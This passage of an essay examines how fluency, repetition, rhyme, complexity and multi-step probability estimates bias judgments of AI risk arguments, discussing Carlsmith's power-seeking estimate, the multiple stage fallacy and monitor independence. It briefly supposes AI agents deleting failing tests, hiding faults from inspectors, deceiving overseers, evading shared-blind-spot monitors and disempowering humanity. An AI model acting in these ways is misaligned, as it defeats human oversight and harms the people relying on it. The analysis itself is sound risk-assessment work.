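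Ye and colleagues also found that paraphrases worked about as well as exact repeats. This matters for alignment strategy because an argument usually spreads in different words. A researcher who has heard the same case for or against a risk at five meetings may find it more convincing at the fifth, even if nobody has added evidence since the first.

The evidence for rhyme is weaker. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) asked 60 students to rate, from 1 to 9, how accurately 30 unfamiliar aphorisms described human behavior. Each student saw some aphorisms in their rhyming form, such as "Woes unite foes", and others with one word replaced, such as "Woes unite enemies". The rhyming versions averaged 6.38, and the two kinds of altered version averaged 5.15 and 5.33. All 60 students denied believing that rhyming aphorisms are more accurate.

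Ease may not explain this result, since the students rated all the versions equally comprehensible. In an eye-tracking experiment in *Rhyme as reason* (2023), people considered rhyming couplets more meaningful but did not generally read them faster. However, differences in reading time for the rhyming words accounted for part of the effect.

In a follow-up, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), the same pair found that the advantage of rhyme shrank when they cautioned people to separate an aphorism's poetic qualities from its content, which suggested an easy remedy. Tonković and Marković (2025), in *Bez alata nema posla. Efekt rime u izrekama*, repeated this experiment with 153 young adults and Croatian sayings. Removing the rhyme lowered ratings by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale under ordinary instructions and by 0.09 points when the instructions told people to consider only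 the meaning. The difference between these reductions was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the caution helped. The effect of rhyme was also much smaller than in the 1999 experiment, at about 3 percent of the scale's range instead of 14 percent.

Findings about names have a more serious problem. Song and Schwarz (2009), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, asked students to rate the harmfulness of invented food additives on a seven-point scale. In a group of 20, additives with hard names like Hnegripitrom averaged 4.12, while those with easy names like Magnalroxate averaged 3.70 (*d* = 0.75). In a second group of 15, *d* was 2, which is very large for psychology.

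Both groups judged the same ten names. *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky* (Bahník and Vranka, 2017) reproduced the result with those names but not with new ones. In one of its experiments, 572 people rated names drawn from the original ten and 50 new ones, and ease of pronunciation had no clear effect on ratings of the new names. Something else about the original names probably made them sound harmful.

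This casts some doubt on related results, which also rest on small sets of names. In *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims*, Newman, Sanson and colleagues (2014) had 105 students judge trivia claims that supposedly came from international students. Participants judged 55 percent of claims true when the source's name was easy to pronounce and 50 percent when it was difficult, but the experiment used only 16 names.

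*Make It Short and Easy* (Silva, Chrobot and colleagues, 2017) reports ten experiments on trust in online sellers. In the first, participants rated the trustworthiness of sellers with easy usernames at 5.18 out of 10 on average, and that of sellers with difficult usernames at 3.97. That gap was about two-thirds as large as the gap between sellers with good and bad reputations. In another experiment, participants could not correct for the usernames even when the researchers asked them to.

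A 2007 experiment suggested that hard-to-read type makes people reason more carefully and so solve more trick questions. This popular finding has held up worse than any of those above. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer et al., 2015) pooled 17 studies with more than 7,000 participants and found no such benefit. So there is little reason to make a policy paper hard to read in the hope that officials will think harder about it.

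### One cause or several

An argument can also be attractive because it explains something with few causes. Tania Lombrozo tested this preference in 2007 with puzzles like this one, which Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) recount in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*. An alien has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only purple spots. The task is to decide whether the alien has Tritchet's syndrome or both of the other conditions.

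Which explanation is more probable depends on how common the conditions are. If 1 alien in 1,000 has Tritchet's syndrome, and each of the other two conditions independently affects 1 in 10, then 1 in 100 has both of those, so the two-cause explanation is ten times as probable. Lombrozo's participants favored the single cause until two causes were at least ten times as probable.

Preferring one cause is easy to identify as a bias here because the puzzle gives all the relevant probabilities. The bias may also be easy to reduce. Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020), in *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?*, gave 221 students similar medical cases but stated the joint probability of the two diseases outright. The number of causes then had no significant effect on how probable the students thought each diagnosis. However, the students also rated diagnoses one at a time instead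 of choosing between them, so the stated probability may not fully explain the result. In a second experiment, instruction about the structure of the explanations made the number of causes matter more, so extra explanation won't necessarily help.

People can also prefer more complex explanations. In 2017 Zemla and colleagues asked participants about real events, such as why China's population wasn't falling after 35 years of the one-child policy. One answer was that minorities and rural people were exempt. Another was that people were living longer and wealthy couples could pay the fine. Participants preferred an answer that combined both.

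Taken literally, the combined answer can't be more probable than either of its parts. But someone who asks "why?" usually wants to know all the main causes, and may take a one-cause answer to mean that nothing else mattered much. If several causes contributed, the longer answer is better and it isn't a mistake to prefer it. The same ambiguity affects questions like "why did the agent delete the failing test?", where a reader may take "training rewarded it for passing" as one cause or as the only cause.

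Lim and Oppenheimer suggest that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. In their first study, 286 people read about events such as a university having a great year, described with either one detail, such as a high ranking, or three. Those who saw three details expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex, at 5.59 on a nine-point scale against 4.95 for those who saw one. Further studies in which people wrote or rated explanations supported this.

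This gives whoever describes an incident some influence over which explanations sound right. An incident summarized as "an AI agent broke into another company's systems" seems to have a single cause, such as a desire for power. If the summary also mentions a disabled monitor, a misjudged capability and a badly isolated test, the incident seems to have several causes. Both summaries can be accurate, and their level of detail often depends only on the available space.

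Unlike these experiments, the one in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how strong a preference for simplicity ought to be. On each trial, a computer picked one of two shapes, chose a hidden point within it, and scattered ten dots around that point. People then guessed which shape the point came from. Under the Bayesian version of Occam's razor, the more flexible shape, such as a line compared with a single dot, receives a penalty that can be calculated. The 202 participants were split into four groups, each tested on a different kind of flexibility.

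In the table, 1 means that people penalized flexibility by the right amount for the original task, and 0 means that they didn't penalize it at all. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which new participants only had to say which shape was closer to the center of the dots. The correct penalty in that experiment was zero.

| What made one shape more flexible | Guess the source (ideal: 1) | Find the closer shape (ideal: 0) |
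|---|---|---|
| More dimensions | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Position of its boundary | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Greater size | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Its geometric form | 2.2 | 2.3 |

Participants penalized extra dimensions far too heavily and extra size hardly at all, so they did not overvalue every kind of simplicity. Their preferences barely changed when the task made simplicity irrelevant, which is more worrying. But this was a visual task with shapes and dots, and individuals differed widely. Applying the correct penalties would have improved accuracy by only about 1 percent, so participants had little chance to notice their errors.

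### Vivid detail, jargon and equations

Added complexity can also make a claim more convincing than it should be. The best-known case is the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told participants about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The error is much less common when people are asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description.

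People can make the same mistake with forecasts. "AI agents will cause a long power outage by 2030" is more probable than "a utility will hand its grid to AI agents to save money, the agents will learn to hide faults from inspectors, and a long power outage will follow by 2030". But the second is easier to picture, and someone who sees it alone may give it a higher probability. A detailed reassurance, such as a story in which a particular monitor catches a particular agent just in time, can have the same advantage.

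Technical language may also impress readers because they take it as a sign of expertise. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. The addition made bad explanations more satisfying to laypeople and to students in a neuroscience course, but not to experts. In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge research abstracts, one of which contained a meaningless equation. Readers trained in the humanities and social sciences rated the research higher with the equation, but those trained in mathematics, science or technology did not.

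These results seem to conflict with the fluency findings, since jargon and equations are hard to process. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* (Okuhara, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2017) reviews an experiment in which needlessly complex essays made their writers look less intelligent. The likely explanation is that readers think less of a difficult text when they blame the writer, and more of it when they blame their own lack of training. An official with no technical background may therefore overrate a safety argument full of equations, while a programmer is more likely to be annoyed by it.

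Longer arguments can also persuade for good reasons. Lim and Oppenheimer cite meta-analyses by Daniel O'Keefe in which people favored arguments that refuted opposing views over ones that only acknowledged them. People also favored arguments with quantitative support and named sources, even when these were longer. So a filter that favors defensible arguments may let a fairly long one through if the extra length answers objections.

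### How far this applies to experts and AI judges

Most participants in these studies were students or online volunteers who spent seconds on claims they didn't care about. An expert who has debated AI risk for years has far more information to judge by. Newman and colleagues say that people rely less on ease as they gain other relevant information, so letter color will hardly affect a long debate. Repetition may still matter, since relevant knowledge doesn't remove its effect.

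Expertise gives partial protection against the other errors. The neuroscientists saw through the bad neuroscience and the mathematically trained readers saw through the nonsense equation, but both groups were judging material from their own fields. Alignment strategy draws on computer science, economics and politics, and few people are experts in all three. Tversky and Kahneman also tested professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that a suspension would follow. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. The forecasters surely knew this rule, but neither group saw both questions.

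In one experiment on longer documents, covered in the review by Okuhara and colleagues, people read easier or harder versions of a company's financial report. The easier version made them more positive about good news and more negative about bad news. If safety reports work the same way, clear writing would make alarming arguments more alarming and reassuring ones more reassuring, and the net bias would depend on which side writes more clearly.

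Small effects can also become important when selection is strict. Suppose a funder scores 1,000 equally strong proposals and supports the top 50. Half are easy to follow, which raises their scores by 0.37 standard deviations, the same as the average effect of repetition. If scores are normally distributed, about 34 of the 50 grants go to the easy proposals and 16 to the hard ones. With an increase of 0.13 standard deviations, the split is about 28 to 22. Few individual scores change by much, but the funder misses more of the real risks that the hard proposals identify.

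AI systems increasingly do some of this judging, and their preferences depend on their training. Piasini and colleagues trained neural networks on the same two tasks they gave human participants. The networks learned nearly ideal penalties for flexibility in the first task and almost none in the second, where the ideal penalty was zero. Those networks were specialized for comparing shapes, but chatbots learn partly from human ratings, so they might also learn the human preference for text that is easy to follow.

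LLM judges can also be biased toward length. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, while GPT-4 did so in only 2. All three models are long obsolete, so little can be inferred about current systems except that judges can differ greatly, which is a reason to test a judge before relying on it.

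### Restating the argument

Telling people to ignore the wording doesn't work reliably, as the experiments with sellers' names and Croatian sayings show. It is better to change the wording and see whether belief moves. Take the earlier argument about agents that a developer tests only one at a time. Here is an easy version:

*Nobody tested these agents together. They will work together. So the tests don't show that they are safe together.*

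And here is a harder version with the same premises and conclusion:

*The evaluation protocol covers only single-agent configurations, whereas deployment entails multi-agent ones. The protocol consequently licenses no inference about safety in the latter.*

Each person should read only one of the two versions, chosen at random, because someone who reads both will find the second easier after reading the first and may try to be consistent. Readers should write down a probability for the conclusion on first reading, since judging truth early seems to weaken the effect of repetition. A few questions about the content can show whether readers failed to understand the harder version or merely found it difficult. The test should also cover several arguments, both alarming and reassuring, because a result from one pair of texts may not hold for others.

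To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.37 at the usual 5 percent significance level, a test needs about 115 readers per version. For an effect of 0.13, it needs about 930. A grant committee of eight is too small to run this test, but it can ask someone to rewrite the proposals that are hardest to follow in plain language before anyone scores them. The test is easy to run with AI judges, because the same system can read each version many times in separate sessions that share no memory. However, those sessions measure only that system's bias, not that of other judges.

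If readers give a conclusion a 60 percent probability when the argument is in plain language and 40 percent when it is in technical language, the difference doesn't show which version they judged correctly. Averaging the two would be arbitrary, because the plain version may have hidden a doubtful assumption or the technical one may have hidden a good reason. Asking readers for a separate probability for each premise helps to find the cause. If the answers differ on one premise, that premise needs clearer wording or better evidence. If the answers agree on every premise but differ on the conclusion, the readers of at least one version have probably combined the premises badly.

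## Judging an argument with many steps

A reader who judges every premise well can still go wrong in combining them. The most basic rule for combining premises favors short arguments. A conjunctive argument is one whose conclusion needs every one of its steps to hold, and the steps can't all hold with a higher probability than the weakest of them has:

P(*A*₁ and *A*₂ and … and *A*ₙ) ≤ the smallest P(*A*ᵢ).

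Adding a step to an argument either lowers the chance that every step holds or leaves it unchanged. If each step has a 90 percent chance of holding given that the earlier steps hold, the chance that all of them hold is 59 percent for five steps and 35 percent for ten.

This is why Zoellner wants arguments to fit into a sentence or two, at least outside pure mathematics. He also wants each claim to be self-evident or backed by evidence. His example of a good argument is that nuclear power is expensive only because regulators require it to be "as safe as possible", which they don't require of other power sources.

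That argument fits into a sentence, but it depends on unstated steps. Regulation has to account for a large share of the cost, and the remaining cost has to be lower than that of solar power. Zoellner himself suggests that a critic might question the first step by asking what fraction of the cost comes from regulation. People who share premises can leave them unstated, so a two-sentence limit favors arguments built on a community's existing beliefs, whether those beliefs are alarming or reassuring.

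An argument can also be long because it is disjunctive, meaning it gives several reasons for its conclusion and any one of them is enough. Suppose a developer gives three independent reasons why its system is safe, each sufficient by itself and each with a 70 percent chance of being sound. The chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 percent. Cutting two of the reasons would shorten the argument but lower that chance to 70 percent.

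### An estimate in six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He split the claim into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given those above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% | 65% |
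| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He reported the result as about 5 percent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. Doubling the estimate doesn't require a major change of mind, since raising the first five premises to 74, 91, 46, 74 and 46 percent would be enough. When a calculation multiplies six factors, modest errors in the same direction can easily halve or double the answer.

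The estimate also changes as premises come true. Someone who now considers the first two true can set both to 100 percent, and multiplying the other four probabilities then gives 9.9 percent. But this assumes that learning the first two were true doesn't change the probabilities of the rest. Those would be higher if the systems came too soon for safety research to keep up, and lower if developers used methods that make the systems easier to control than Carlsmith expected.

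Carlsmith warned about several weaknesses of his method. People may not fully imagine how their views would change if the earlier premises were true. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the final estimate. And the catastrophe could happen even if a premise is false, for instance if someone builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity rather than because of strong incentives. His figure is therefore a lower bound, though he thought he would be much less worried if one of the premises failed. He also pointed out that using very few premises can hide how many things have to be true, which is a problem for anyone who insists on short arguments.

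Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, argued that Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate was far too low. He said that if people try to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, their answer tends toward 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for the three-step version in Carlsmith's appendix. Since 5 percent lies between these, Soares suspected that it came mostly from the method.

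The coincidence is weak evidence, because the range from 1.6 to 12.5 percent is wide and Carlsmith's premises were not all near 50 percent. Checking whether the answer changes with the number of steps would be more informative. Carlsmith's three-step and six-step versions agree, but he had tried to make them consistent, so their agreement doesn't show much. Soares was worried about the effect of adding steps, yet his own quick estimates were still lower with six steps (69 percent) than with three (77 percent).

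In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith said that some claims really are conjunctive. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards encounter a shark and be struck by lightning, it is right to multiply the probabilities. He thought that the case for an AI catastrophe needs at least two or three separate claims: that the technology arrives, that aligning it is difficult, and that people fail to cope. He conceded that he might have underestimated one connection, because if AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it may also be able to take over completely.

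### How a product can go wrong

Soares suspected the multiple stage fallacy, which is making a claim look improbable by splitting it into many stages and giving each too low a conditional probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates it in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages and gave Trump a 50 percent chance of passing each, which multiplies to 1.6 percent. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74 percent.

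Yudkowsky divides the fallacy into three parts, one of which is failing to condition each stage's probability on the earlier stages. A forecaster who imagines Trump winning the early primaries should also imagine having learned that he is a stronger candidate than he seemed, and should raise the probabilities of later stages. Yudkowsky thinks even people who know this rule adjust too little, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one does.

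Forecasters also ignore alternative routes to an outcome. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but as Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out, Trump won so many delegates that he skipped that stage.

The remaining part is the habit of giving middling probabilities to everything. Suppose a claim has a 90 percent probability, and a skeptic splits it into 24 stages. If the skeptic gives each stage 95 percent, which sounds confident, the claim ends up with a probability of only 29 percent (0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29). Reaching 90 percent would take about 99.6 percent per stage, and people who have read about the dangers of overconfidence may be especially reluctant to go that high.

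Arguments for doom can contain the same error. Someone might argue that 24 things will change once AI systems are too powerful for anyone to correct, that developers must prepare correctly for all of them, and that success is therefore very unlikely. That argument treats the 24 changes as nearly unrelated problems. If one good training method would solve most of them together, the chance of success depends mainly on whether developers find that method.

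However, it is easy to overuse the charge of fallacy. The rule

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*) × P(*C* | *A* and *B*)

is a theorem, so an estimate that follows it can only go wrong through the numbers or by leaving out other routes. Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning in this way, which seems too strong. Under his post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters there used the method all the time. Jeff Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), describes the fallacy as a way to "screw up predictive modeling", which leaves room for doing it well.

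Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work, so Kaufman had a personal interest. One commenter explained how conditioning could matter there. If a frozen body stays preserved for decades against the odds, the likely reason is that cryonics has become big and successful, which would also make a method of revival more likely. Other commenters objected that Yudkowsky had not identified a mistake in Kaufman's numbers.

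Silver's forecast is also a single case, which became an example because it failed. Events with a 2 percent probability sometimes happen, and Arbital concedes that a low estimate may have been reasonable in August 2015. The gap between 25 and 74 percent after four stages is better evidence of a mistake.

### The dispute over 2.6 percent

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the risk that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 percent. He listed five things that could prevent this:

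| What could prevent the disaster | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers find better methods that work | 70% | 30% |
| An alarming near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI isn't capable of defeating humanity | 20% | 80% |

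Disaster requires all five to fail, so he multiplied the last column: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026.

He knew about the multiple stage fallacy and denied committing it. He said each number already assumed that the earlier protections had failed. He argued that Trump was likely to pass the remaining stages once he had passed the early ones, but that even if AI systems are misaligned and nobody has had a warning, it is far from guaranteed that everyone dies. He added that people also make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, by not multiplying when they should.

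In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms replied that saying one has conditioned on earlier steps is not enough. His best evidence is the reasons given for the third row, which include directing an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many different environments. That row already assumes ordinary training has failed, so the same reasons for optimism are counted twice.

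Harms suggests merging the two rows. Their combined chance of success is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91 percent, so using that figure for the merged row wouldn't change the final risk. But someone who accepts 70 percent for each row might not accept 91 percent for the merged one. If they estimated 80 percent instead, the final risk would be 5.8 percent.

Harms also lists routes to disaster that the table leaves out, such as deliberate misuse, a single rogue system in a world of mostly aligned ones, and a gradual loss of human influence without any attack. Leaving out misuse is easier to excuse than the other omissions, because Bentham's Bulldog had separately given it a probability of about 8 percent. On that point, the two partly disagree about what the 2.6 percent should measure.

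Another complaint is that Bentham's Bulldog fell back on general uncertainty at each step. Harms illustrates the problem with someone who knows nothing special about any particular year, and so gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each one. Multiplied over a century, those chances imply a 63 percent chance of extinction. Uncertainty about the steps can make the final answer alarming or reassuring, depending on whether survival or extinction requires every step.

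Harms then makes a similar argument. He says a near miss would save humanity only if an AI is scary and people notice, join forces, win, and keep the technology banned. He borrows a line from Bentham's Bulldog to suggest that five steps at 80 percent each would succeed only a third of the time. He is partly teasing, but his argument needs the same caution as the one he is criticizing, because a scare serious enough to unite governments would also make a lasting ban easier.

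Better conditioning could raise or lower the 2.6 percent estimate. If ordinary training fails, the problem is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog thought, so the chance that other methods work might be 50 percent instead of 70, which would raise the risk to 4.3 percent. If people are also slower to respond than he expects, and the chance of a shutdown is 40 percent, the risk is 6.5 percent. But if training fails visibly, the chance of a shutdown might rise to 80 percent, which would lower the risk to 2.2 percent even if other methods still have only a 50 percent chance of working. Counting the same reasons for optimism twice is the more serious problem, because it can only make the risk look too low.

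Harms would use only two stages, whether people build superintelligence and whether it turns out fine if they do. This avoids counting anything twice, but the second stage has to cover every technical and political question about what happens after superintelligence is built. Most of the disagreement would also remain. Harms considers how much Bentham's Bulldog trusts training methods the hardest part of the dispute to resolve, and no choice of stages will settle whether those methods work.

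### Counting routes instead of steps

A disjunctive argument reverses the arithmetic. If the routes are independent and route *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that at least one holds is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

If six independent routes each have a 50 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63/64, or 98 percent. Adding steps to a conjunctive argument pushes the estimated probability toward zero, while adding routes to a disjunctive one pushes it toward 100 percent.

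This explains why Soares was unimpressed when Carlsmith restated his argument in positive terms. The positive version is disjunctive because humanity avoids the catastrophe if any one of the six premises fails. But its 95 percent chance of survival comes from the same calculation as the 5 percent risk, so it can't be used to check that estimate.

Soares instead proposed a conjunctive argument about survival. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent gets a 22.5 percent chance of survival. (Soares stressed that these weren't his own numbers.) Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if some of the conditions aren't met. For example, researchers might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years.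 Others make the same objection to Carlsmith's own six premises, arguing that not all of them are necessary.

Adding up the probabilities of many routes to a risk can also exaggerate it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each route can produce a large overestimate of the total. It adds that people rarely do this with explicit numbers, and more often just say that the case for something "is disjunctive" and leave the listener to assume a high probability.

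Suppose someone lists ten ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. If each has an independent 10 percent chance, the total chance of catastrophe is 65 percent. If each really has a 2 percent chance, the total is 18 percent. If all ten depend on the same condition, such as AI systems learning to deceive their overseers, the total could be as low as the probability of the most likely one.

The same is true of a list of arguments. Zoellner treats a group of short arguments for doom as one, because he thinks most of them rephrase the same idea. He gives the group one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds. (That would raise his starting figure of 13 percent to 23 percent, not to the 30 percent he states.) Counting the arguments together is sensible if they share a premise. But his policy of ignoring long lists goes too far, since a list may contain one good argument that doesn't depend on the others.

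This mistake can also occur in reassuring arguments. A developer might claim that ten monitors that each catch half of all dangerous actions will together miss fewer than one in a thousand. That is correct if the monitors fail independently, but if all ten run on the same model and share its blind spots, they might miss nearly half.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Some reassuring arguments end in a much smaller number than 2.6 percent. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss how far to trust such numbers, with particle colliders as their main example. Let *X* be a disaster and *A* the claim that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

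P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

The calculated risk is only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw in the theory, the model or the calculation, and the risk given a flaw is one in ten thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in ten million to the total risk, a hundred times the calculated risk. Making the calculation more precise wouldn't help. To justify a lower number, one would need better reasons to believe that the argument is sound, or independent evidence that the disaster is unlikely even if the argument is flawed.

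A flaw in an argument for safety removes a reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that there is danger. P(*X* | not *A*) should therefore equal the risk one would have estimated without the argument.

The same formula has a smaller effect on the estimate by Bentham's Bulldog. If there is a 25 percent chance that his five stages misdescribe the problem, and the risk is 10 percent in that case, the total risk is 4.5 percent. The formula also lowers extremely high estimates. If an argument implies a 99 percent chance of catastrophe but has a 20 percent chance of being unsound, and the risk is 10 percent if it is unsound, the total risk is 81 percent.

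A long argument usually has more places for a flaw, so Zoellner is right that length can be a reason for caution. But someone who doubts a long argument should move their estimate toward what they would have believed without it. The conclusion of a flawed argument may still be true for other reasons, whether it was that a system is dangerous or that it is safe.

### Estimating the same risk in several ways

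The developer in the earlier example tests its AI agents one at a time and then lets thousands of them exchange messages. To estimate how likely this is to cause serious damage within a year, someone might start with three steps: the agents interact in ways that the tests didn't cover (90 percent), an error spreads to many agents (40 percent), and the staff don't stop it in time (30 percent). The product is about 11 percent. The following procedure, illustrated with made-up numbers, checks that estimate.

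1. Condition on the earlier steps by asking what would explain them. If an error has spread to many agents, they probably share a weakness, and monitors built on the same model may share it too. Raising the last step from 30 to 50 percent gives 18 percent.
2. List other routes to the same outcome. An outsider might trick a single powerful agent into doing serious damage without any error spreading. If the chance of damage by all other routes is 6 percent when the main story doesn't happen, the total is 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.06, or 23 percent.
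3. Vary the number of stages. Ask someone who hasn't seen the breakdown for the overall probability, and suppose they say 10 percent. Ask another person what has to go right for the year to pass safely. They might say that the agents need proper isolation (90 percent), the monitors have to work (85 percent) and the staff have to respond quickly (90 percent). That gives a 69 percent chance of a safe year, and so a 31 percent chance of serious damage if all three are really necessary.
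4. Compare the results, which are now 10, 23 and 31 percent. Averaging them would hide the reason for the disagreement, so ask each person what they assumed. Perhaps the one who said 10 percent took it for granted that the monitors would fail independently of the agents. The developer can test that by giving the monitors examples of errors that the agents are known to make.

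## Setting the standard of proof: missed risks against false alarms

Someone who has estimated a risk still has to decide whether the estimate is high enough to act on. A developer that can test its monitors in an afternoon should probably do so whether the risk is 10 or 31 percent, but one that would have to cancel a product might reasonably want more evidence first. Accepting only defensible arguments also sets a threshold, even if nobody has put a number on it, because a claim passes only if its support can survive criticism. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed risks.

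### A filter that looks fair

In an invented example, an organization receives 1,000 claims about risks, 350 of them simple and 650 complex. Each group contains 50 true claims. The reviewers accept 80 percent of the true simple claims but only 30 percent of the true complex ones. They also accept 10 percent of the false simple claims and 2 percent of the false complex ones.

| Claims | True, accepted | True, rejected (misses) | False, accepted (false alarms) | False, rejected |
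|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 simple | 40 | 10 | 30 | 270 |
| 650 complex | 15 | 35 | 12 | 588 |

The reviewers rejected 70 percent of the true complex claims but only 20 percent of the true simple ones. An auditor can discover this only by checking the rejected claims. Among the accepted claims, 57 percent of the simple ones (40 of 70) and 56 percent of the complex ones (15 of 27) are true, so the reviewers look even-handed.

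The difference in miss rates doesn't prove that the filter is biased, because the evidence for the two groups may not have been equally strong. The complex claims in this example were less likely to be true (7.7 percent against 14.3 percent), so reviewers who held both groups to the same standard could have produced this table. To test for bias, the organization could collect pairs of claims, one simple and one complex, that well-informed people consider equally probable, and see whether reviewers reject the complex one more often.

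Even an unbiased filter can be too strict, however. Of the 623 complex claims the reviewers rejected, 35 (5.6 percent) are true. Whether that rate is low enough to ignore depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

### When a small probability is enough

Let *p* be the probability that a risk claim is true, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting on the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and ignoring it has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is therefore better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

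*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm (*M* = 50*F*), the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent.

At that ratio, the organization should not ignore the claims the filter rejects. Ignoring the 623 rejected complex claims costs 35 × 50*F* = 1,750*F*, while acting on all of them costs 588*F*. Ignoring the rejected simple claims costs 500*F*, while acting on all of them costs 270*F*. The organization would do better with no filter. Acting on all 1,000 claims costs 900*F*, while the filter's 42 false alarms and 45 misses cost 2,292*F*.

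The answer depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is only 20 times as bad, the rejected complex claims are still worth acting on as a group, but the rejected simple ones are not. If a miss is less than about 17 times as bad, neither group is worth acting on.

The harm from each kind of error also depends on what "acting" means. A claim with a 2 percent chance of being true might pass the threshold for a week of testing but not for a year's delay. *M* should include only the harm that the action would prevent. If a safeguard would halve the damage, *M* is half the damage.

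Often the best option is to investigate a claim further. Suppose a brief investigation involves a loss of 0.1*F*, confirms 80 percent of true claims and wrongly confirms 10 percent of false ones. Investigating all 623 rejected complex claims would then contribute 62*F* to the total loss, the resulting false alarms 59*F* and the 7 remaining misses 350*F*. The total of 471*F* is less than the loss from acting on every claim and about a quarter of the loss from ignoring them. But this assumes that the investigators don't share the first reviewers' blind spots.

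The same rule applies to reassuring claims. With *M* = 50*F*, a developer should take precautions unless it is at least 98 percent sure that its system is safe, so it needs much stronger evidence to accept a reassurance than to act on an alarm. A false alarm can also do more harm than a miss. If a false alarm would make a hospital switch off a diagnostic system that saves many lives, and a miss would cause only a few billing errors, the threshold for raising the alarm should be well above 50 percent.

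The rule is easy to abuse when someone can make up the values for *M* and *F*. An advocate who says that *M* is a billion times *F* lowers the threshold to about one in a billion, and nobody can tell whether a complicated claim is more or less likely than that. The rule works best when people can tell, at least roughly, whether the probability is above or below the threshold, as with 5.6 percent and 2 percent.

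### Values in the standard of evidence

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this risk forces scientists to make value judgments. Evidence never establishes a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. It takes more evidence to conclude that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than to conclude that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

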